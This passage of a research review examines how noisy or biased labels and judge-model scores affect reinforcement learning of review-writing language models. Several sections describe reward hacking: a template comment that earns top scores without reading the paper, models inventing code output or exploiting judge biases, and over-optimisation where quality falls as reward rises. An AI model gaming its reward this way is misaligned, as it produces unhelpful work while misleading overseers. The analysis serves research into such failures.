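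*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also reports modest losses from reward errors when training a small model with GRPO. The model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 48.4 to 47.8 when 10% of correct answers went unrewarded, and to 46.8 when 10% of wrong answers earned a reward.

All these experiments draw new errors each time the model meets an example, whereas a mistaken human label stays the same. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that this makes random reversals a poor model of real errors. They replaced the reference answers to mathematics problems with wrong answers from a language model. An earlier study had used the same answers and found little harm, but Zhu and Kang found that about 16% of them were correct. After they removed these, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were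 wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

Their second experiment is closer to the case of review comments because people made the errors, partly because of ambiguous language. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset in which people had translated questions into database queries, and corrected 62% of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. That drop is significant, though perhaps small for so many wrong labels. A wrong query usually gets no credit, whereas an annotator who gives a comment a 4 instead of a 5 is only slightly off.

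*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports results close to clean training in most settings with up to 30% wrong answers. This may not conflict with Zhu and Kang's results, which also show small losses at low error rates. Tolerance at higher rates varied widely. Alibaba's Qwen models tolerated 70% wrong answers in mathematics and science, while Qwen on graph problems and Meta's Llama both got worse at 50%.

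Results for Qwen need particular caution, and 44 of the 46 studies in the review that train a model use it. According to Gupta and Joshi, one Qwen model improved by 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark after training on completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points for correct ones. Llama and another model family gained little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the reason, and one possibility is that Qwen had seen the benchmark before. If a model improves without a meaningful reward, its improvement under a noisy reward is weak evidence that such a reward can teach something new.

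### A template that earns a high score

Systematic errors need a different test, because the model can change its writing to trigger them. Suppose a model starts with an empty comment and adds two stock phrases. The second asks for an ablation study, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. A judge that applied RevUtil's rules literally would probably give these scores:

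| Comment | Actionability | Grounding and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| "The evaluation could be stronger." | 2 | 2 |
| "The evaluation in Section 4 could be stronger." | 2 | 4 |
| "The evaluation in Section 4 could be stronger. Please add an ablation study that removes each component in turn." | 5 | 5 |

The model could write the last comment without reading the paper, since many machine-learning papers have their experiments in or near Section 4 and most methods have components. If the paper already contains the ablation study, the comment is wrong, but its scores don't change, because neither label measures correctness.

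Suppose the model writes the first and last of these comments and two careful ones about real flaws. The judge gives the careful comments average scores of 3 and 4, because one leaves the location unclear and the other doesn't spell out the remedy. The four rewards are 2, 5, 3 and 4, and the advantages are −1.34, 1.34, −0.45 and 0.45. Training therefore makes the template more likely and the careful comment that scored 3 less likely.

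The template also works on other papers, whereas a careful comment about a particular flaw usually doesn't, so averaging over many papers doesn't remove the template's advantage. Averaging over 1,000 papers shrinks a random error with a standard deviation of one point to about 0.03 points, but the template's lead of 1.5 points over the group's mean would stay about the same until other comments scored as well.

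A more demanding scale, such as Wu and colleagues' scale, which reserves the top score for a short plan, might only lengthen the template. A model could add "report the mean over five random seeds" and "a drop of more than one point would resolve this concern" to every request. A judge with access to the paper could notice when a templated comment requests an ablation study that the paper already includes, but only if it were instructed to check.

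### Experiments with errors that a model can learn

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of random and systematic errors. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and tampered with the checker in various ways. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result.

Systematic rejections of correct answers had a similar effect. In one run, the checker rejected every correct answer in English, and a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then got better at arithmetic. GPT-4o makes this kind of error when it systematically scores questions too low for actionability. A review-writing model could avoid the low scores by turning its questions into instructions, but it would then sound too certain when it needs to ask.

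Wrongly accepted answers were more harmful. When the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write code it couldn't run and to invent the output.

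Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the model shows the rewarded behaviour at the start and whether outputs with that behaviour are better or worse than the rest of their group. A common behaviour that appears in better outputs leads to a plateau, because soon every output earns the reward and the model has nothing left to learn from. When the behaviour appears in worse outputs, it leads to collapse if it is common and tends to die out if it is rare.

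At the start of training, comments that name a section and request an experiment are probably better than average. If so, these results suggest a plateau, in which every comment does both and the judge can no longer tell the good ones from the rest. A collapse would be more likely if comments that follow this template replaced ones that require a close reading. Both predictions extend results on arithmetic to a very different task, and Egashira and colleagues list rewards based on written criteria as something still to test.

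*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested such rewards. A judge model scored answers to medical questions and other instructions against written criteria. The paper describes this score as the sum of the true reward, a bias that depends on the text, and noise. The experiments added a known bias by giving a bonus for a feature such as certain words or self-praise. The trained model exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers. On the instruction-following task, it was exploiting the favoured words by step 116 but did not start exploiting self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, until step 478.

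If this pattern holds for reviews, a model will first find the most plausible signs of a good comment, such as a table number. However, the bonus was 0.5, and Wang and colleagues counted an answer as successful if it scored above 0.5 without the bonus. Real judges may have weaker biases that take longer to find. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model did not exploit the bonus in two settings because the rewarded behaviour was too rare for it to discover.

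Researchers studied imperfect rewards before judge models became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised language models against a learned reward and used a separate, fixed reward model in place of human judgement. As optimisation continued, the fixed model's score rose and then fell. This reward over-optimisation supports the argument's conclusion in an extreme form, since quality eventually declines while the reward keeps rising.

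Recent work finds the same pattern with written criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They then had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the trained model's answers on a separate benchmark. GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness can't explain this, because the two scores would still rise and fall together. The stronger judge can also make mistakes, and Yang and colleagues concede that its errors may have changed as the answers did.

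They blame part of the problem on generic criteria such as "well-organized", which reward the same trick on every question. Most criteria in these medical and scientific tasks were written for a particular question, but the criteria of actionability, grounding and specificity are the same for every paper. Rewards for review-writing models may therefore be easier to exploit.

A judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with a panel of three stronger models. On answers from an untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria. The paper then examined criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly counted as met during training. All three panel members rejected 39% of these in the first stage and 65% by the end, as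 training shifted the model towards answers that the judge wrongly accepted.

Many of the judge's mistakes could also occur with review comments. It gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, read in claims the answer never made, or accepted a mention of the right topic instead of the precise point. A judge that makes the last mistake could count "the ablation in Section 4 is insufficient" as specific, although the reviewer never says what is missing.

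### High agreement on the wrong standard

A more accurate judge reduces these errors. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, which agreed with the panel on 92% of the criteria, the panel's score rose with the reward. The share of newly credited medical criteria that the whole panel rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the written criteria. But when they judged overall quality without the criteria, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the prompts, according to Gupta and Joshi. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The criteria were mostly about whether an answer mentioned certain things, so the model had learned to mention more.

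The training judge and the panel agreed closely here, yet optimising the score still harmed a quality that other judges valued. The labels for review comments leave room for a similar problem, because a comment can score 5 for both actionability and grounding while being wrong or trivial. Even if annotators agreed perfectly on those scores, rewarding them wouldn't encourage the model to check its claims against the paper.

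Higher agreement can make a reward easier to exploit. If annotators disagree about whether authors could find the passage a comment refers to, a team could raise kappa by telling them to look for a section or table number instead. A judge trained on their scores would then reward a stock comment that mentions Section 4 more consistently.

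## Review-writing systems trained on these labels

In 2026, researchers described at least four review-writing systems trained with rewards or preferences related to grounding, specificity or actionability. Fang and colleagues trained ProReviewer, Wu and colleagues trained RbtAct, and *ActReview* introduced a system of the same name. In *REM-CTX*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026) trained a fourth on the scores of small classifiers. All four start from open models with about 8 billion parameters.

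None of the four systems uses human scores on RevUtil's scales as its reward, so annotators' disagreement about those scores can affect training only indirectly, for example if a judge's rubric reuses ambiguous wording from the scales. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* turns the grounding and specificity scale into criteria for a reward model, but none of the four systems used that model.

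| System | What training favours | Scorer during training | Reported agreement with people | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | Grounding and technical depth, plus rule-based checks | GPT-OSS-120B | None | Three other models and five human reviewers |
| ActReview | Requirements written for one paper and one weakness | GPT-5.4 | Kappa of 0.63 to 0.65 on which output is better overall | Claude and human annotators |
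| REM-CTX | Coverage of nine aspects, and agreement with notes on figures and novelty | Small classifiers | None | None |
| RbtAct | Comments that led authors to revise more | GPT-5, which sorted authors' replies | 89% of replies in the right category | A judge model and human raters |

### What each system learned from

ProReviewer reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims, questions and notes. Every strength or weakness in its review must cite entries in the log. Fang and colleagues first trained it on example sessions from a much larger model, then used GRPO. At first, they rewarded it only for valid actions, a complete review and an overall rating close to the human reviewers' average. Later, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, also scored each finished review for grounding and technical depth, and the average of the two scores had twice the weight of any other reward.

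For ActReview, GPT-5.4 rewrote real reviewers' criticisms using the authors' replies, turning each into a claim about what is wrong, followed by suggestions on what to change, where, how and to what effect. Annotators judged 84.8% of 500 sampled rewrites acceptable, with a kappa of 0.78. The model first learned to write such comments through supervised training on examples, then trained with GRPO using a separate rubric for each combination of paper and weakness. GPT-5.4 wrote each rubric from several of the model's attempts and two good comments, then used it to score new attempts. Attempts that invented content or addressed the wrong weakness received no reward.

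One of these rubrics is for a paper that reports tests on artificial point clouds, sets of points that represent shapes, but gives no numerical results. A high-scoring suggestion must propose an experiment that varies properties such as curvature, name a measure such as reconstruction error, and say where the results should go. The companion rubric for claims penalises stock complaints about ablations that have no basis in the paper. A boilerplate request for an ablation study would therefore score low here, although it could satisfy a generic rubric for stronger empirical validation. However, GPT-5.4 builds the rubric around one known criticism and its likely remedy, so a sound but different suggestion may score poorly.

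Taechoyotin and Acuna add up nine scores between 0 and 1 for how far a review covers aspects such as criticism, examples, praise, and suggestions and solutions. The score for suggestions and solutions is the closest to actionability, but a review can contain many suggestions that authors can't carry out. Two further rewards are based on machine-written notes about the paper's figures and novelty. For each topic, a classifier picks out the relevant sentences in the review, and the reward is the share of them that agree with the notes. A review with one safe sentence about a figure can therefore score as high as one that discusses ten figures correctly. The two classifiers were trained on labels from a commercial language model, and their F1 scores were only 0.69 and 0.66.

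RbtAct has no reward model. Wu and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of comments, one preferred and one rejected. For each comment y, let Δ(y) be the logarithm of its probability under the model being trained, minus the logarithm of its probability under the starting model. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(β[Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preferences count. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred comment relatively more likely.

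A pair's influence on training is proportional to σ(−β[Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)]), so it shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair as labelled. If β times the difference is 2, this factor is 0.12. If the labels are reversed but the model ranks the comments correctly, β times the difference might be −2 and the factor 0.88. Once the model has learned the general pattern, a mislabelled pair can therefore have about seven times the influence of a correctly labelled one.

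GPT-5 did most of the labelling for RbtAct, and people checked samples of it. Two annotators who matched 944 comments to authors' replies had a kappa of 0.80, and the automatic matches had an F1 of 0.91 against their agreed answers. GPT-5 put 89% of the replies into the right category, and the annotators' kappa on that task was 0.79. If GPT-5's errors are independent, about a fifth of the pairs of preferred and rejected comments include at least one reply in the wrong category, although many would still have the right order. In another 11% of the pairs, the preferred comment led to a finished revision and the rejected one to a specific plan. That difference may depend on how much time the authors had before the deadline.

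Length can't explain much of what RbtAct learned, because the preferred comments average 65 tokens (words or parts of words) and the rejected ones 63.

### Actionability without a reward for it

ProReviewer's actionability score rose from 0.12 after supervised training to 0.46 after reinforcement learning, on a scale from 0 to 1, although Fang and colleagues did not reward actionability. Its score for grounding, which they did reward, rose from 0.23 to 0.64.

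Much of this improvement came from learning the required format. Reinforcement learning raised the share of well-formed reviews from 29.2% to 98.7%. The average over all five measures, which include how close the overall rating is to the human one, rose from 0.19 to 0.57 across all reviews and from 0.43 to 0.58 among well-formed ones. Fixing the format alone would have raised the average across all reviews to about 0.43, accounting for more than 60% of the total gain.

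The published figures don't give actionability scores for well-formed reviews alone, so the estimated gain among them depends on how malformed reviews scored. If malformed reviews scored zero for actionability, well-formed ones must have averaged about 0.41 before reinforcement learning and gained only about 0.05. If malformed reviews scored about 0.09, their average over all five measures, the gain among well-formed reviews was about 0.27.

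ProReviewer's method of investigation may matter more for actionability than its reward does. Fang and colleagues rebuilt ReviewRL, an earlier review-writing system, with ProReviewer's base model, training stages and rewards but without its method, and it scored 0.33 for actionability. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters that was only prompted to follow the method scored 0.46, the same as the trained ProReviewer. Checking a claim against the experiments gives a reviewer more information about what is missing, which should make it easier to tell the authors what to add.

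### Whether other judges agree

Three models scored ProReviewer's finished reviews, and none of them had supplied its training reward. All three scored ProReviewer higher than ReviewRL on actionability, but they did not all rank it the same way against TreeReview, which runs on the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Judge | Actionability: ProReviewer | ReviewRL | TreeReview | Verifiability: ProReviewer | ReviewRL | TreeReview |
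|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V4 flash | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| RevUtil model | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

TreeReview's lead on verifiability comes almost entirely from the RevUtil model's scores. Without them, ProReviewer would be slightly ahead, by about 0.52 to 0.49. Fang and colleagues attribute the lead to TreeReview's larger base model, since ProReviewer's procedure scores 0.59 with that model. The larger base model may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why ProReviewer scores 0.61 from DeepSeek-V4 flash and 0.16 from the RevUtil model.

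The scoring of comments without a claim may contribute to the gap. Fang and colleagues' rubric gives these comments a 0 for verifiability, and RevUtil's human annotators agreed very poorly on which comments contain no claim. A judge could sharply lower a system's average if it often labels comments as having no claim when others rate them as well supported.

For ActReview, GPT-5.4 wrote the training comments, built the rubrics, scored the outputs during training and then judged the results. Its scores for different rewards therefore need particular care:

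| Training | Actionability of suggestions | Overall quality of suggestions | Technical accuracy of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 65.2 | 62.8 | 62.1 |
| GRPO with one fixed rubric per task | 64.1 | 61.0 | 60.0 |
| GRPO with a direct score from the judge | 72.4 | 68.7 | 65.8 |
| GRPO with a rubric for each paper and weakness | 77.6 | 73.4 | 68.5 |

The fixed rubric did not improve actionability, while the instance-specific rubrics raised it by more than 12 points. *ActReview* treats differences of less than two points as trends, so the small drop under the fixed rubric may mean nothing. The gap between the fixed rubric and the direct score is harder to explain, because each applies one set of general criteria to every paper.

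No other judge scored all four versions, but Claude, which was not used in ActReview's training, compared the final system with three others on 200 instances. The table shows ActReview's win rate on actionability, with ties counted as half a win.

| ActReview compared with | GPT-5.4 | Claude | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbtAct | 54.8 | 56.5 | 54.5 |
| DeepReviewer-14B | 83.6 | 78.0 | 77.3 |
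| Gemini 3.1 Pro, told to use ActReview's format | 63.6 | 64.1 | 64.9 |

GPT-5.4 gives ActReview a noticeably larger advantage than people do only in the comparison with DeepReviewer-14B, so there is little sign that it favours ActReview in general. Its kappa with people on which output is better overall is 0.63 for claims and 0.65 for suggestions, and Claude's is 0.63 and 0.62. The two models agree more with each other (0.73 and 0.68) than with people, so they probably share some errors. Claude's agreement with GPT-5.4 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from a second group of people would be.

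The classifiers that supplied REM-CTX's rewards also scored its reviews in the evaluation, and Taechoyotin and Acuna report no scores from another judge. REM-CTX's top overall score therefore mostly confirms that GRPO raised the scores it was used to optimize. Systems built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored higher on criticism, examples, and suggestions and solutions, the aspects most relevant to authors who want to revise a paper.

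### What people preferred

Five experienced reviewers compared ProReviewer's reviews with those of six other systems without knowing which system wrote each one. They preferred ProReviewer to every other system on actionability, grounding and technical depth, but agreed only moderately with each other on actionability. The ratings that Fang and colleagues fitted to these choices imply that people would prefer ProReviewer to ReviewRL about 68% of the time on actionability, 79% on grounding and 81% on technical depth. The actionability advantage is less certain than the other two because the 95% intervals of the two systems' actionability ratings overlap slightly.

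ReviewRL used the same rewards, so ProReviewer most likely outperformed it because of ProReviewer's investigation method. Human evaluators did not compare ProReviewer's reviews from before and after reinforcement learning, so the human results can't show what the reward added.

ActReview's human evaluation compares it with eight rival systems on 200 instances. Two graduate-level annotators with reviewing experience made the same choice (ActReview, the rival or a tie) in 93% of comparisons. *ActReview* gives no chance-corrected agreement figure in its main text or its appendix on human evaluation. Readers can't calculate one from the 93% alone, because it also depends on how often the annotators chose each option. The win rates don't show this, since a rate near 50% could come from evenly divided preferences or from many ties.

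The two annotators' kappa can be estimated from the results for the judge models. GPT-5.4 agreed with people on 81% of the overall judgements about claims, with a kappa of 0.63, which implies chance agreement of about 49%. The other published pairs of agreement and kappa imply between 47% and 51%. If chance agreement between the annotators was also about 50%, their 93% agreement gives a kappa of (0.93 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.86. This estimate assumes that the other qualities and rival systems had similar shares of wins, ties and losses.

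A kappa of 0.86 would be very high for this kind of judgement. In other tests, annotators rated ActReview's output on a three-point scale, and their quadratic-weighted kappas were around 0.7. ActReview's annotators may have found the comparisons easier than ProReviewer's did because they judged short outputs about one named weakness instead of whole reviews. They could also have relied on the same visible cue, such as the headings for what, where and how to revise.

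The headings alone don't seem to explain the preference for ActReview. On actionability, its win rate among human judges was 56.3% against GPT-5.1 writing freely and 59.7% against GPT-5.1 using ActReview's format. Against Gemini, the rates were 63.5% and 64.9%. *ActReview* suggests that output structure accounts for part of the system's lead, but if so, the rival models should have done better on actionability when they used the same structure. With 200 instances, each rate has a margin of error of up to about 7 percentage points, so the leads over free-form GPT-5.1 and RbtAct could be due to chance.

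People also rated ActReview before and after reinforcement learning in two tests, using a scale from 0 to 2. For the first, independent reviewers found 175 weaknesses in 50 recent papers without seeing the original reviews or replies. The average score for whether a suggestion would resolve the weakness rose from 1.51 to 1.70, and the average for usefulness to authors from 1.61 to 1.68. The annotators' mean quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.71. In the second test, on 100 other instances, the share of outputs that were both scientifically valid and concrete enough to carry out rose from 61% to 74%. That difference is only just significant if one treats the two sets of outputs as independent samples.

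These ratings support the result from the GPT-5.4 evaluation that the instance-specific rubrics improved on supervised training. People did not rate the versions trained with the fixed rubric or the direct score, so only the GPT-5.4 evaluation supports the advantage over those rewards.

RbtAct scored highest on actionability among the systems Wu and colleagues compared, which included GPT-5-chat and a version of RbtAct without preference training. Its scores averaged 3.46 out of 5 from human raters and 3.38 from the judge model. On the study's demanding scale, the average comment still left authors some details to work out. Its groundedness and relevance were about the same as those of the other systems.

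ActReview's evaluation is a second, indirect test of RbtAct, although largely the same research group ran it. On actionability, people preferred ActReview to both RbtAct and GPT-5.1 by similar small margins, with win rates of 54.5% and 56.3% respectively. RbtAct therefore seems to be about as good as a much larger model on the quality that Wu and colleagues trained it for. It did worse on depth, where ActReview's win rate was 67.5% against RbtAct and 55.3% against GPT-5.1.

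### Technical errors and signs of gaming

A model can game its reward by writing comments that score better without being more useful. None of the four studies documents a model that learned to do this for specificity or actionability, but only some of their tests could have detected it.

The clearest warning sign comes from REM-CTX, where criticism was the only aspect whose score fell during training, while most of the others rose. Taechoyotin and Acuna weight all nine aspects equally, so a model can drop some criticism and still increase its total by adding praise and discussion of the results. They call this a trade-off and suggest grouping the aspects. Without human ratings, it is unclear whether the reviews became less useful or just criticized more concisely.

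ActReview's technical errors are better documented because annotators in the test with 175 weaknesses marked every output that was not fully correct and recorded what was wrong with it.

| Outputs with this problem | GPT-5.1, same format | Gemini, same format | ActReview, supervised training only | ActReview, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any technical error | 29.1% | 28.0% | 29.1% | 28.0% |
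| Severe technical error | 6.9% | 10.3% | 9.7% | 6.3% |
| Unsupported weakness | 4.6% | 10.3% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Overstated necessity | 5.7% | 10.3% | 19.4% | 17.1% |

ActReview improved actionability without increasing technical errors overall, but more than a quarter of its outputs still contained one. It also often presented one possible revision as the only acceptable one. For example, if a paper's claim is too broad for its evidence, the authors could either run another experiment or narrow the claim, and a comment that demands the experiment may create weeks of unnecessary work. On RevUtil's actionability scale, a direct demand scores at least as high as advice that leaves the choice open.

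The reward probably didn't create this habit, since it was slightly more common before GRPO. It more likely comes from the supervised data, in which each criticism comes with a remedy inferred from what the authors did. *ActReview* proposes rewarding conditional language and the recognition of alternatives.

Two other results suggest that ActReview did not learn a template. The first is a fall in what *ActReview* calls a specificity score, a count of section references, technical abbreviations and numbers. For claims, it fell from 0.96 after supervised training to 0.57 after GRPO, although the text describes it as improving. A model that was padding its claims with table numbers would have raised the count. The second is that GPT-5.4's rubric score rose from 0.59 to 0.65 during GRPO.

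The other result comes from asking the systems about weaknesses that the papers did not seem to have. A model that relies on stock complaints would criticize the paper anyway. ActReview correctly declined in 71.4% of these cases after supervised training and in 78.3% after GRPO, compared with 31.4% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 selected the 360 cases, and a human check of 29 confirmed 27. Giving no reward for unsupported criticism may have helped, though ActReview still invented a weakness in more than a fifth of the cases.

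Two human reviewers checked 120 points from ProReviewer's reviews against its log and the papers. They found that 84.2% of the points followed from the log entries they cited and that all of those entries were faithful to the paper. Some of the remaining points used numbers from the wrong row of a table, an error that can leave a comment looking well grounded. Fang and colleagues also tested the systems on 115 papers into which Dycke and Gurevych had inserted logical errors. ProReviewer's reviews mentioned only 27% of the errors, compared with 17% for ReviewRL, so a grounding reward can teach a model to point to parts of a paper without teaching it to find what is wrong there.

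### Whether the differences come from reliability

*ActReview*'s comparison of rewards comes closest to a test of how label quality affects training. But the rewards differ in their criteria as well as in how consistently GPT-5.4 can apply them. An instance-specific rubric covers details on which eight comments about one paper are likely to differ, so it may separate good comments from bad ones more reliably than a general rubric. It also specifies which flaw matters, which could make the scores more valid even if they were no more repeatable. Scoring the same comments repeatedly under each reward would help to tell these explanations apart.

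The direct score raised actionability by 7 points over supervised training with general criteria, while the fixed rubric had no effect. This complicates any explanation based on general versus specific criteria. Small differences in the prompts or chance differences between training runs could be responsible.

ProReviewer's grounding reward worked reasonably well even though grounding and specificity is the label on which RevUtil's annotators agreed least. This is only weak support for the argument that a label with a low kappa can still provide a useful reward, because the reward came from GPT-OSS-120B applying a rubric, not from those annotators' scores. Fang and colleagues also found that their chosen reward weights produced a higher average than equal weights (0.57 against 0.52), but reweighting a score does not change its reliability.

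REM-CTX's comparison of rewards is no more informative. Taechoyotin and Acuna report that each of the two rewards for agreeing with the notes improved the score it was aimed at. But agreement with the novelty notes was highest in the version with neither reward, at 0.58, compared with 0.56 in the version with both. The paper also gives conflicting descriptions of the versions, as separately trained models and as one model with some of its input removed. If the second description is right, the comparison can't show what the rewards did.

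Comparing the systems with each other doesn't show the effect of label reliability either. RbtAct's annotators agreed well about authors' replies, while Fang and colleagues report no figure for human agreement for ProReviewer's training judge, but the two systems also differ in their base models, data, training methods and tasks. No published experiment with a review-writing system appears to have varied label reliability while keeping everything else the same. It is therefore unknown how much more actionable RbtAct's or ActReview's comments would have become with cleaner labels, or how much label noise their training could have tolerated.

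## Ways to get more dependable labels and rewards

Adding annotators reduces random error but not bias that they all share. The other remedies also correct only some kinds of error, so a team needs some idea of why its annotators disagree before choosing one.

| Remedy | Error it addresses | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More annotators | Random error and individual strictness | Shared bias | Several times as many scores |
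| Separate yes/no checks | Different readings of a combined scale | Wrong or trivial comments that pass | A coarser reward |
| Comparisons | Differences in strictness | Disagreement about which comment is better | No absolute score |
| Training on the spread of scores | False certainty about disputed comments | Shared bias | Several labels per comment |
| Penalising or dropping disputed outputs | Unreliable individual rewards | Errors on which the judges agree | Hard cases count for less |
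| Checks against the paper | Criticism with no basis in the paper | Poor judgement of what matters | Full papers and expert readers |

### More annotators for each comment

If k annotators score every comment and their errors are independent and equally large, the reliability of their average depends only on k and on the reliability r of one annotator:

r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

The British psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published this formula separately in 1910. Averaging k annotators' scores keeps the real differences between comments and divides the error variance by k. For grounding and specificity in RevUtil, r is 0.435, so the average of three annotators' scores has a reliability of 3 × 0.435 / (1 + 2 × 0.435), or about 0.70.

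| Annotators | Actionability | Grounding and specificity | Share due to real grounding and specificity, if annotators share a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.9 takes about six annotators for actionability and about twelve for grounding and specificity. The first few annotators help most: when the best of eight comments is chosen by average score, the gain in grounding and specificity rises from 0.94 standard deviations with one annotator to 1.19 with three, but only to 1.35 with twelve. Comments on the same paper are harder to tell apart. If one annotator's reliability among them is 0.27, as in the earlier example, reaching 0.9 takes 24 annotators.

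A team that trains a judge model may do better to collect scores for new comments than more scores for comments it has already scored, because random errors also average out across comments. Several scores per comment are most useful in the test set, where noise in the human scores makes a good judge look worse than it is.

The last column of the table is based on the assumption that 0.300 of the 0.435 reflects real differences between comments, and that the other 0.135 comes from the annotators' shared habit of scoring a comment higher when it mentions a section number. The Spearman–Brown formula counts both parts as signal, so with twelve annotators it gives 0.90, although real differences account for only 0.62 of the variation in the average. Adding annotators could not raise that share above 0.300 / 0.435, or 0.69.

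Judge models have the same problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error of J judges as

σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

where σ² is the error variance of one judge and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. As J grows, the variance falls towards ρσ² and no further.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven families. The models labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets, on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had already labelled each item. On the main dataset the correlation (ρ) was 0.39, so the nine models carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models would not raise that above 2.6. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single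 model was right on 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Even when all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 items, they were wrong on about 29 of them. Kohli counts the most common human answer as correct, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous items.

Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone are not enough to detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge adds a point to comments that mention a table, the scores are the same as unbiased judges would give if those comments really were a point better. To detect such an error, a team needs outside evidence, such as authors' reports or a check against the paper. Errors in that evidence look like an error shared by all the judges, so Afrin and Shihab's correction requires two outside measures whose errors are unrelated. Such measures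 may be hard to find. The rankings of two held-out judges from different model families correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which are closer to review comments.

### Separate yes/no checks

Annotators who read a combined scale differently may agree if they score its parts separately. *CoCoReviewBench* describes "two key components" of grounding and specificity to its judge, but the judge gives one score for both. A team could instead ask separately whether a location is identifiable, whether the reviewer names a change, and whether they give a method.

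Take the comment "Table 4 should include a stronger baseline." On RevUtil's actionability scale, an annotator who thinks the authors would know which baseline to add gives a 5, and one who thinks they would not gives a 3. Both would probably answer the three questions in the same way:

| Check | Answer | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is a location identifiable? | Yes, Table 4 | Whether Table 4 compares methods at all |
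| Is a change named? | Yes, add a baseline | Whether the table already has a strong one |
| Is a method given? | No, the reviewer names no baseline | Whether the authors would know which one to add |

The annotators now agree because the third question is about what the reviewer wrote, while the scale is about what the authors would understand. In a field with one obvious baseline, the "no" makes the request look less clear than it is. The stock request for an ablation study in Section 4 would pass all three checks if the reviewer spelled out the procedure, whether or not the paper needed the study.

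Annotators can still disagree on yes/no questions. Choudhary and colleagues' crowd workers reached a kappa of only 0.49 on whether a sentence calls for action, and RevUtil's annotators rarely agreed on which comments contain no claim. In *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, all the models tested were most accurate on whether a comment contains a claim. That accuracy is poor evidence that the question is clear, because random guessing is right half the time on a yes/no question but only a fifth of the time on a five-point scale.

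Adding up three checks also gives only four possible rewards. In many groups, every comment would get the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. ActReview's rubrics for each paper and weakness should produce fewer ties, but someone has to write and check a new rubric for every case.

### Comparisons

Comparing two comments, instead of scoring each separately, removes the effect of some annotators being stricter than others. If both comments are on the same paper, it also removes the effect of anything that raises the scores of all comments on that paper. A preference for longer comments or for comments that cite table numbers can still decide which one an annotator chooses.

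Annotators also still disagree about the order of the comments. If scores are normally distributed and strictness plays no part, a reliability of 0.435 means that two annotators would prefer the same comment in about 64% of random pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For actionability, they would agree on about 71% of pairs. Strictness matters little in RevUtil, so comparisons would probably help little there.

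Choosing the better of two comments also doesn't show how good either one is. The preferred comment may be excellent or only less bad than the other, and a tool that advises reviewers has to distinguish these cases. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* criticizes most reward models for this reason and presents one trained to score each text separately against written criteria. Comparisons can also take more work, since eight comments form 28 pairs.

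### Training on the spread of scores

The reward models in that study learn from a single reference score. A model receives a reward of 1.5 for matching the reference and 0.5 for any other score on the scale. If three annotators gave a comment 5, 5 and 3 and the reference is 5, predicting a 3 gets the same reward as predicting a 1. The best strategy is always to predict the most common score, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to learn where annotators disagree.

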